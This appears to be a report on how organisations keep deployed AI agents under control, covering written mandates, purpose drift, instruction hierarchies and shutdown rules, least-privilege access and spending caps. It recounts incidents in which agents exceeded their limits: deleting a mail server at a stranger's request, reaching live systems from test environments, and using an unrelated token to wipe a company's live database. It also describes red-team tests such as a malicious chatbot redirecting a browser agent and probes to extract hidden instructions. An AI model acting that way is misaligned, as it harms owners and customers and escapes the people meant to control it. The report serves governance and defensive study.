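# Institutional and organisational measures for keeping deployed AI systems under human control

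## What it means for an organisation to control an AI system

Organisational control of AI consists of the arrangements through which the people who build or use an AI system decide what it is for, monitor what it does, and change or stop it when necessary. Some of these arrangements are engineering measures, while others belong to management and law and determine who may give instructions, who checks the results, and who is accountable for them. Firms have long had to settle these questions for employees, contractors and machinery. The questions arise again with AI systems because many now work alone for long periods inside an organisation's accounts and files.

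Developers and deployers share control of an AI system. A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", builds an AI model or system. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts organisations that design or adapt one. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services. A hospital that buys a tool for reading scans is a deployer, and a bank that retrains a purchased model for its loan desk is both. The developer determines how the model tends to behave, while the deployer determines most of the conditions in which it operates. Bengio and colleagues group these conditions under three headings: how critical the processes the system affects are, what it has access to (the internet, cloud computers, other software), and what it is permitted to do, such as run code or make payments.

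### From advice to action

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with limited human involvement, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to the user. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a high-performance computer. Such an agent may read the input files and error logs, change the job's settings, and perhaps restart a service. The model is then part of a control loop, and the quickest fix available to it may not suit the institution that assigned the task.

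Someone normally sees an AI system's bad recommendation before it does any harm, but when the system can act directly, a bad action may be complete before anyone reads about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the difference in terms of speed, scope and reversibility, all of which can change once a system has permission to act directly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) records a case in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent.

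Agents also act with the organisation's credentials and choose their actions while running. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) concludes that good behaviour in the model cannot replace limits on its authority. An agent's authority comes from its deployment and is separate from the model's alignment, meaning the fit between its behaviour and what people intend. Even a perfectly aligned agent can misuse a master password if it is given a careless instruction.

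An AI system that only gives advice can still have consequences for the organisation using it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) examines the case of Air Canada's customer-service chatbot, which carried out no transactions but gave an answer about bereavement fares that differed from the airline's accurate written policy. A tribunal held the airline liable. A system can also influence decisions when a manager has the final say. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that draws up the list of options can hold real authority even though a manager approves the decisions. An organisation therefore has to consider what a system can bring about, directly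 or indirectly, as well as what it is permitted to do.

### Technical and institutional control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to constrain or stop it.

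Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that orders parts. Engineers have tested its off switch, and it works. On a Friday night, the agent begins ordering the wrong component in bulk. The engineer on duty notices, but company rules let only the system's business owner use the switch, and that person left in March and has not been replaced. The head of purchasing assumes the IT department is in charge of the agent, while IT assumes purchasing is. The orders continue until Monday, even though the company has complete technical control of the agent.

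Naming a new owner would have provided the authority, but the orders might still have gone out if no alert reached that person, if the owner's bonus depended on keeping the agent running, or if the supplier shipped within minutes. Some actions cannot be undone, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control over these exists only if someone can intervene beforehand.

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that governance staff fear agents will keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. Rules for a model's own conduct do not settle who has that responsibility. Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires that its models never resist shutdown, and Rosenbacke and colleagues ask in reply who controls the shutdown mechanism and who decides to use it.

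Organisational control in turn depends on technical control. A director with full formal authority cannot halt a system that the engineers cannot locate, or one that finishes before the order arrives. Organisations also cannot assume that technical control works. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in its preliminary report that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking, as the news outlet Rudaw reported, and in mid-2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues assume working technical control and write about the people. There is reason for caution about their remedies, because they argue from older institutions such as banking supervision, without a trial in any AI deployment, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. The distinction between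 technical and organisational control does not depend on such a trial, since the Friday-night case shows that one can exist without the other.

### Oversight and control

An organisation can supervise an AI system without having the power to change what it does. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) found that regulators and researchers often treat "oversight" and "control" as the same thing, and they propose distinguishing the two by timing and level. Control is operational and is used to prevent failures before or during a system's work, through measures such as hard spending limits, sealed test environments and required human approval. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy, as with audits, accident reports and legal liability. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to prevent future ones.

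When oversight prevents harm, it does so by triggering a control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an alarm for unusual behaviour, which helps only if the person it alerts can then intervene. The idea has a precedent in research on company boards, from which they take a definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In that research, overseeing means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

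Oversight alone is sometimes enough if the harm can be undone, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it, but not if a mail server is deleted without a backup. Whether an arrangement counts as oversight or control also depends on where managers draw the system's boundary. For example, a human inspector at the end of an automated production line can be seen as overseeing the machinery or as part of a larger, controlled process. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to managers but want them to document it, along with what the arrangement is meant to prevent and how it can fail.

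Other researchers use "human oversight" more broadly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the deliberate work of people who monitor a system, judge its behaviour and intervene where necessary. Because this definition includes the power to act, an organisation that appoints someone merely to watch has not yet provided human oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in organisations that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Manheim and Homewood describe the same problem from the operator's perspective, where a person ticks a box in a process that was not designed to take their judgement into account.

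### Accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision, with possible consequences if the decision was inadequate. Rosenbacke and colleagues take these two parts, answerability and consequences, from theories of public accountability. A log that names the approver of every deployment provides only answerability. They call the name "decoration" if the approver's explanation cannot lead to correction, repair or sanction.

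Responsibility for an AI agent's actions has to fall on people. A human scientist running the physics simulation knows that a reckless shortcut may affect their future, and *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues that this knowledge steadies the work before anything goes wrong. When an agent takes the shortcut, people respond afterwards by investigating and changing its access. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* therefore asked that at least one human party be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Choosing that party is hard because several people could usually have prevented the harm, and each can blame another. In the mail-server case, the candidates include the person who made the request and the owner who had configured no access controls. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) adds that accountability depends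 on enforced governing structures, and finds no broad agreement on what those should be.

### Losing control by successive delegation

Accounts of losing control over AI usually involve a system that resists. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from a passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their own control decays. Rosenbacke and colleagues see this process happening inside organisations, which they think give control away one delegation at a time.

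A company could gradually lose practical control of a parts-ordering agent. At first the agent drafts orders and a buyer approves each one. The buyer almost never changes anything, so the company lets small orders through without review, and later raises the limit. Somebody connects the warehouse schedule to the agent's order feed, and finance starts using the same feed for its forecasts. Two of the three buyers move to other work and the third retires. Then the manager who commissioned the agent leaves. Each decision was reasonable at the time, but nobody decided that the company should be unable to buy parts without the agent. The board still has the legal right to switch the agent off, but doing so would now halt the factory, and no one on the staff remembers how the company chose its suppliers.

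The best evidence for the loss of skill comes from studies of ordinary office software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm where reliance on automation made both individual staff and the organisation as a whole complacent. People became less aware of the work the software had taken over, let their own competence slip and assessed its output less carefully. Workers and managers can both fail to acknowledge such erosion. According to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*, the firm learned only after the system was gone that its employees could no longer perform core accounting tasks. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, examined an IT service firm whose managers discontinued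 software for managing fixed assets. They described the deskilling that this revealed and ways to recover from it, so the damage need not be permanent. These case studies, all of accounting software and by one group of researchers, establish that reliance on automation can erode skills, but not how often it does.

The evidence for current AI is thinner and concerns individuals. In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers went without language models for a time. One said they would have declined to take part if they had had a coding assignment in that period, because they had never done one without ChatGPT. Departments may differ from individuals because colleagues can cover for one another, but only while some of them still know how to do the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that replace experienced staff too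 quickly lose the people who know a system's history, can diagnose an unfamiliar failure and could train successors.

Agents also complicate control because they can keep running after the people who set them up have left. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an agent stores the instruction, but the purpose behind it is lost when the person who had it leaves. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running, while only one in five had a process for retiring agents. They advise treating these figures as rough, since the survey came from a vendor of control tools.

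Successfully shutting down an AI system may not undo the harm it has already caused. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) recounts how the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare-benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress, although the algorithm had been out of use since 2019. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this concern to whole societies, where AI could gradually displace people from economic and political life without anyone ever seizing control.

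### The proposed remedy

This report examines the proposal that clear purposes, institutional direction and accountable structures can prevent this slide. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions*, similarly treat agents as delegated decision-makers and rely on institutional oversight to keep them trustworthy. To work for the parts-ordering agent, these measures would have had to make someone decide afresh each time its role widened, and give that person the power to refuse. Researchers dispute whether institutions can keep control of systems more capable than the people overseeing them, but the manufacturer's trouble could have arisen without an unusually capable system.

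The measures run from approval to withdrawal. The organisation first writes down the system's purpose and who may direct it. Without this record, nobody can recognise purpose drift, the slide into uses that the original approval never covered. The purpose determines the system's permissions under the principle of least privilege, which allows only the access that the task needs. An accountable owner, a named person, answers for the purpose, the limits and the system's continued use. While the system runs, approval gates make it wait for a person before certain actions, and monitoring shows what it does in between. Warnings from monitoring have to reach someone with stop authority, the recognised power to halt the system. Outside supervisors check whether insiders use these powers, and the law can require organisations to have them. Withdrawal comes last and requires staff who can still do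 the work, or another way to get it done. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) arranges ten principles for managing agents in a similar order, from least privilege at the design stage to interruptibility and human oversight in operation, and *CAGE-1* (2026) lists duties for company agents through to decommissioning. The measures depend on one another. An owner cannot judge whether an agent has exceeded its purpose if nobody wrote that purpose down, and a manager can hardly use stop authority if the factory cannot run without the agent.

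## Defining what a system is for and who may direct it

A written purpose limits an AI system only if someone can compare it with what the system is doing and notice a mismatch. "Improve customer service" is too vague, because almost anything a customer-service agent does could count as an attempt at it. A usable statement names the intended use and the uses the organisation has ruled out. It identifies the people the system will affect, including those who don't use it, and defines success and failure in figures that somebody will collect. Managers can then decide whether to deploy the system and agree in advance which later changes will require them to reconsider.

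Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that human staff can work from vaguer instructions than AI agents because they absorb their employer's wider aims through training and conversation, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Nobody can rely on this with an AI agent, so the person delegating the work has to write the wider aims down in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It consists of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions, which are the circumstances in which the agent must hand a matter to a person. The agent works alone within the agenda, and afterwards the person who delegated the work reads the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda.

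Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would cancel the time saved, while occasionally reviewing the general pattern would be too coarse to protect details such as a student's unpublished results. An agent can also get every small decision right and still miss the point of the work, like a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but does not follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues borrow a test for this from the philosophy of human control over machines: a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would have been different had the reason been different. The test also applies to purpose statements, where a sentence limits the system only if removing it would change how engineers set the system up.

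### A mandate for a refund agent

Suppose an online retailer instructs an agent to "resolve complaints quickly". The agent could satisfy that instruction by paying every claimant immediately or by closing every complaint unread. Either approach would keep the average time to close a complaint very short, and that is probably the measure the manager had in mind. The retailer actually wants customers to get the money it owes them without a long wait. A mandate for that might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

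| Part of the mandate | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Decide and pay refunds for late, missing or faulty goods bought on the retailer's own website, within 60 days of delivery or the promised delivery date |
| Excluded uses | Scoring customers for fraud; offering vouchers in place of money; handling complaints about staff |
| People affected | Customers, people who received the goods as gifts, and the clerks who take referrals |
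| Amounts | Up to £50 an order, £100 a customer in any 90 days, and £4,000 a day in total |
| Exceptions | No payment on an order that the customer is already disputing with a bank, and none to an account other than the one that paid |
| Points of referral | Any injury or safety hazard, legal claim, suspected fraud, contested refusal, amount above the limits, or request for a person |
| Success | Clerks agree with at least 97 per cent of a weekly sample of decisions, and customers reopen fewer than 5 per cent of complaints |
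| Failure | Agreement below 95 per cent in any week, or a single payment outside the limits |
| Fresh approval | A new model or supplier, a new source of data, a new country or product line, or another department's use of the agent's output |

The daily total limits losses from fraud spread over many small payments. Without it, a fraud ring that had learned to write a convincing complaint could file 1,000 claims of £49 overnight from different accounts and collect £49,000 without any single payment breaking the £50 limit. With it, the agent stops after 81 of those payments. Baum and colleagues regard this kind of risk as characteristic of agents, whose actions may each matter little but have a severe cumulative effect.

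Limits on amounts cover only what the agent pays out. The agent can also do harm by wrongly refusing a £30 claim, which would not appear in any spending report, so the mandate requires contested refusals to go to a clerk. The size of a claim can also be a poor guide to its seriousness. If a customer reports an electric shock from a £25 toaster, a person has to see the complaint even though the amount is well within the limits, because other customers own the same toaster.

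The retailer can test all this before any customer uses the agent. It has the agent decide 1,000 old complaints that experienced clerks have already settled, without making any payments. If the mandate requires 97 per cent agreement and the agent matches the clerks on 940, the retailer should not deploy it on these terms. It could narrow the mandate to missing parcels, where the courier's records are enough to decide most cases, or conclude that a simple rule applied to those records would work without an agent. Managers have to fix the threshold before the test, because a team that has spent six months on a project will find reasons to accept 94 per cent.

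A careful mandate can still fail in practice. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and responsibility lies in a different place for each. The retailer's managers might forget to cover gift cards, which would be a failure of specification. If they count the 60 days from delivery and an engineer counts them from the order, that is a failure of translation. A compliance failure occurs if the agent has the right instructions but doesn't follow them. Inspection fails if the agent's mistakes are all in the logs but the clerk samples only refunds and never looks at refusals. Better wording cannot prevent a compliance failure, so the retailer would also build the amounts into the payment system as a restriction on the agent's access.

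### How one firm drew its boundaries

Researchers have seldom watched from the inside as an organisation worked out such limits. Nabben did so for *AI as a constituted system* (2024) at BlockScience, an engineering services firm where she also did contract work. She took part in meetings, read the firm's internal chat and interviewed colleagues while they connected an OpenAI language model to the company's knowledge base. Staff could question the resulting tool, KMS-GPT, through Slack. It retrieved relevant passages from the firm's documents, and the model used them to write an answer.

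The system was meant from the start to be an easily accessible, interactive source of knowledge to support existing work, but most of its boundaries came later. The chat version grew out of a remark Nabben made in a meeting, and a first version appeared in Slack two days later. Staff were already playing with it when the operations team began drafting a policy, using ChatGPT for the outline. The chief operating officer asked for a "quick brake check" on what data the team that built it had fed in and whether the firm risked breaching its confidentiality agreements. That team had used only non-confidential material, such as publications, shareable meeting recordings and chat channels open to the whole company.

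These exchanges produced something close to a mandate. KMS-GPT was for internal testing, and staff could not use it for client projects or public material. Under the policy, a person had to review any output before sharing it. The technical team met weekly and the wider team monthly to monitor the system. If the model misbehaved, the technical team could change its access to data, alter the server settings or switch it off. If an employee misused it, the operations council would respond and could call a review meeting. The draft left some questions open, including whether the rules for generated text should also cover code. The team also found that the tool was reading the channels it posted in, so its old answers became source material that it could repeat.

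Nabben concludes that people can govern a language model effectively within a specific setting, given distinct policies, clear lines of responsibility and local feedback. She expects this to become far more complex when several organisations with different aims share a system. The study supports a modest version of her conclusion, because BlockScience was a small private firm whose staff already researched governance, and Nabben was a participant as well as an observer. The tool answered questions but took no actions, and for a time it ran on a colleague's laptop. The study can record how the group arrived at its limits, but it cannot establish that they prevented harm, because Nabben had no second firm to compare and the tool had few ways to cause harm.

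### Purpose drift

An approval can outlast the conditions that justified it. In *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 article on the Oxford Business Law Blog, Erpenbach describes systems that keep their approval, documentation and place on the risk register while their practical role changes. This is purpose drift, though Erpenbach does not use the term. In one of her examples, staff defer to a tool meant to support their decisions until their own sign-off becomes a formality. In another, a company that adopted a model to summarise documents starts using it to rank or screen them, which is a different use with different legal exposure. A supplier can also cause drift by updating a model whose paperwork still refers to the original authorisation.

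The refund agent's use could drift beyond its mandate even if it never paid out more than £50. The agent writes a short note on each complaint, and the fraud team finds that the notes help identify customers who complain often. The mandate excludes scoring customers for fraud, but nobody on the fraud team has read it. A few months later, the website stops offering next-day delivery to anyone whose notes contain the phrase "repeat claimant". The notes now affect how the retailer treats people who don't know the notes exist. An audit of the agent's payments would find nothing wrong, because the agent is still doing exactly what it did on its first day.

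Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", in which a company periodically confirms that the system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as the one it approved. She also proposes that boards treat material model updates, supplier changes and new connections to other workflows as events that may reopen approval. At each review, directors would ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and record whether that is still the role they approved.

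A firm can tie a review to an update or a new connection because each has a date, but staff come to defer to an agent gradually. To detect this, the firm would need to track a figure such as how often clerks overturn the agent's recommendation, and even a falling rate is ambiguous because the agent may have improved. What counts as "material" is also open to argument, particularly when a supplier updates its models often. Erpenbach argues from the way approval processes work and gives no figures on how common drift is, but her central point is hard to dispute. BlockScience offers a small example of people knowingly and openly expanding a system's role. When the experiment informally ended, the team gave the tool a new name, its own resources and a plan to move it to a permanent server and later link it to other organisations' knowledge systems.

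### Whose instructions come first

Even an agent with a good mandate will receive instructions from several sources. The company that trained the model sets rules, the retailer adds the mandate, and customers make requests. A complaint may also include an attachment containing text that looks like an order. Developers try to prevent mistakes such as the mail-server deletion in *Agents of Chaos* by training models to rank instructions by who gave them.

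OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the "chain of command" governs how a model reconciles conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, gives the order as platform (OpenAI), developer, user. A "developer" is a business that builds an application on OpenAI's model, and is usually the deployer, like the retailer here. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

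Root-level instructions come only from the Spec, and deployers and users cannot set them aside. User-level principles hold until a user explicitly overrides them, while guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override. Deployers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If a customer tells the refund agent to ignore the £50 limit, the retailer's instruction takes precedence, and if the retailer asks for something that a root-level rule forbids, OpenAI's rule takes precedence. The customer can still ask for shorter answers. Under the new Spec, models must also not get round a restriction by delegation or indirect action, so the agent would be barred from asking a second agent to pay the remaining £40 of a £90 claim.

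OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rejects training models to do whatever they judge best for people, on the grounds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. OpenAI accepts that under its approach a model will follow some instructions whose results people dislike.

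A ranking is little help when nobody's instructions cover the case. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI gives this as a reason for the October revision, arguing that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions well enough to use judgement in such cases. The danger is that a model will guess what somebody really wants and act on the guess. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI allows a model to raise consequences the user has overlooked, but forbids it to treat a prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that a model should warn people who are being foolish, then let them go ahead. He approves of much of the revision, but his main complaint is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to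 do in a difficult case.

A chain of command also can't determine which person speaks for the retailer. If the head of customer service wants faster refunds and the finance director wants fewer, the model can receive both requests as instructions from the same deployer. The retailer has to settle that disagreement itself, which is one reason to name an accountable owner.

### Rules on correction and shutdown

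The October Spec has a new section on human oversight. According to Mowshowitz, it requires a model to actively support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and to make its actions legible to them. The model should also report any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, and voice its disagreements with people's decisions. A separate root-level rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without that rule, a model might do damage because it mistook a live system for an exercise.

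OpenAI loosened its rules in one respect by moving the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code would bar the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide model development from 2027 and to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct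 to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about controlling future systems. The ban on hidden reasoning makes the shutdown rule more useful, because if a model conceals its reasoning, engineers could learn too late that they should switch it off.

Both documents describe the companies' aims. Microsoft's is a draft for future development, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Newsroom America reports. Developers around the world have begun to publish such specifications, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing them and identified eight open problems. A retailer can use a published specification to compare suppliers or to support a complaint when a model departs from it, but relying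 on one as a safeguard would be rash.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

OpenAI writes the Spec, so its rules outrank those of its customers. A retailer will probably accept a similar condition from any large supplier, but the Pentagon would not accept one from Anthropic. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to security.

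Anthropic's two conditions were excluded uses, much like those in the refund mandate, except that the supplier wrote them. There is a good case for letting a supplier set such limits, because it may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and once it has handed the model over unconditionally it has little say if the customer's purposes change. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument also has force, since commanders who depend on a model cannot be sure of their chain of command if a private company can change how the model behaves. Another objection is that elected governments, not companies, should decide what the armed forces may do within the law, though this is weaker where legislators have not yet considered what the technology makes possible.

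Each side has so far won one ruling. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

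Both cases concerned whether the government's designations were lawful, a narrower question than who should set the limits on a model's use. However, the September ruling gives a developer that wants government contracts more to lose by insisting on its own limits. Most deployers have far less power over a supplier than the Pentagon does. Before signing, the retailer can find out which uses its supplier forbids and whether the supplier may change the model without notice. It can also write into the mandate that a change in either will reopen the approval.

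## Limiting what a system can reach and do

A mandate may cap refunds at £50, but the refund agent can still pay out £500 if its account in the payment system allows it. The retailer therefore has to turn each line of the mandate into a permission that software enforces. To handle refunds, the agent has to read orders, delivery records and complaints, and send money back to the card used for the purchase. The mandate doesn't require it to open staff files or change prices, so it should be unable to do either.

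The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives guidance on setting such limits before an agent starts work. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions that its tools and permissions make possible, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A larger action-space mainly makes mistakes more serious, while more autonomy mainly makes them more likely. A cautious retailer can restrict the action-space by removing the agent's power to pay and having it draft decisions for a clerk, or it can leave that power in place and restrict autonomy by making the agent follow a fixed procedure for every claim.

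IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions where an organisation has the choice, because a model may not follow an instruction but cannot call a tool that the system withholds. Google and three Singapore agencies encountered this problem when testing agents that operate a web browser. They used a malicious chatbot to instruct the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and in some runs the agent did so. A list of permitted sites could have prevented this, although it would also block any useful site left off it.

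Automatic blocking seems to be uncommon. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Only 11 per cent said that their organisation automatically blocks actions outside an agent's scope, while 38 per cent said that it requires a person's approval for them and 24 per cent that it requires a log entry. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in the answers.

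IMDA's framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Companies supplied most of the framework's case studies themselves. The case studies show how limits can be designed, but contain little data on whether those limits prevented any harm.

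### Identities and least privilege

If an agent uses an employee's login, or an account that several programs share, nobody reading the log can tell which actions were the agent's. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The log should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. With separate identities, a retailer can cut off its refund agent without locking out its clerks.

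Issuing these identities, tracking them and deleting old ones takes time. Existing identity systems also suit agents poorly. They usually assume fixed permissions and a single person behind each account, whereas an agent may serve several people with different rights in the same hour, or start other agents.

Once an agent has an identity, the organisation can attach permissions to it under the principle of least privilege. IMDA advises that permissions expire after a set time or session, that the agent be unable to pass them on, and that nobody give an agent more access than they have themselves. Narrow permissions limit the damage whatever the cause. A refund agent that cannot change the payee's account cannot redirect a refund to a fraudster, whether the attempt results from a model error or from text hidden in a complaint.

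An organisation can test whether the limits it sets on an AI system work. Knovel, a Singapore consultancy, tested an agent that the property company City Developments Limited uses to answer questions from staff with different access rights. The testers logged in as restricted users and asked indirectly about forbidden subjects. For example, they used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

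Least privilege can make an agent much less useful. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible. They can warn engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing event, which an agent confined to engineering files could not do. The company is stricter with its first agent that talks to outsiders, which sees only selected data and receives each message only after employees have checked it. The company's reasoning is sound but incomplete, because an internal agent that reads emails or web pages also takes in text from strangers.

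### Caps, test systems and reversible actions

The refund mandate's daily cap of £4,000 limits the total loss, and a rate limit controls how quickly a fault can cause it. At ten payments of £50 a minute, the agent would reach the cap in eight minutes, probably before anyone looked. At ten an hour it would take eight hours, and a clerk who noticed after four could save half the money. These limits can also delay valid refunds on busy days. If a courier's strike leaves 300 customers with valid claims of £40 each, the agent can pay only 100 of them that day, and the other 200 have to wait or go to a clerk.

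Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, sets a new cap every month for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expenses and the largest total it may transfer, which is base salary plus a margin. If salaries total £400,000 and the margin is 5 per cent, the agent can transfer at most £420,000. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. A tight margin catches smaller errors but will also halt a legitimate payroll in a month with large bonuses. The cap on the total does not stop the agent from dividing the right sum wrongly among the staff.

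Separating test systems from live ones lets an agent fail without hurting customers. This works only if the agent has no route to the live system, so the test system needs its own credentials and network connections as well as its own label. Even AI developers have got this wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and broken into real organisations' live systems. Strict separation also makes tests less realistic. A refund agent tested only on invented customers may do worse with real ones, and a faithful copy of the live system is expensive to maintain.

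An organisation can also let an agent take only reversible actions at first and withhold the rest until it knows more. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be moved, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Many actions fall in between, and a delay can make some of them reversible. The retailer could hold each refund for 24 hours before releasing the money, so that a clerk could cancel a bad batch, but honest customers would then wait an extra day. Delaying deletion also has a drawback, because the organisation keeps data that somebody wanted gone.

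### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of the system that developers use for testing.

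The agent came across a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds. The volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article for IBM based partly on an interview with Crane.

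Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

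The deleted data could be recovered in the end. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable when they still existed. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and the infrastructure provider said the data was back. Even so, a backup is of little use to a rental clerk with customers waiting if nobody can find it.

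Crane blames both suppliers. He had bought the most capable model on offer and given it written rules against destructive commands, as such vendors advise. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, but concedes that its interface did not make clear which one to choose. Both men had interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway wanted to keep its customers, but they agree on the command, the token and the missing delay. Crane also published the agent's explanation, which listed the safety rules it had broken. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not match what produced its behaviour, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

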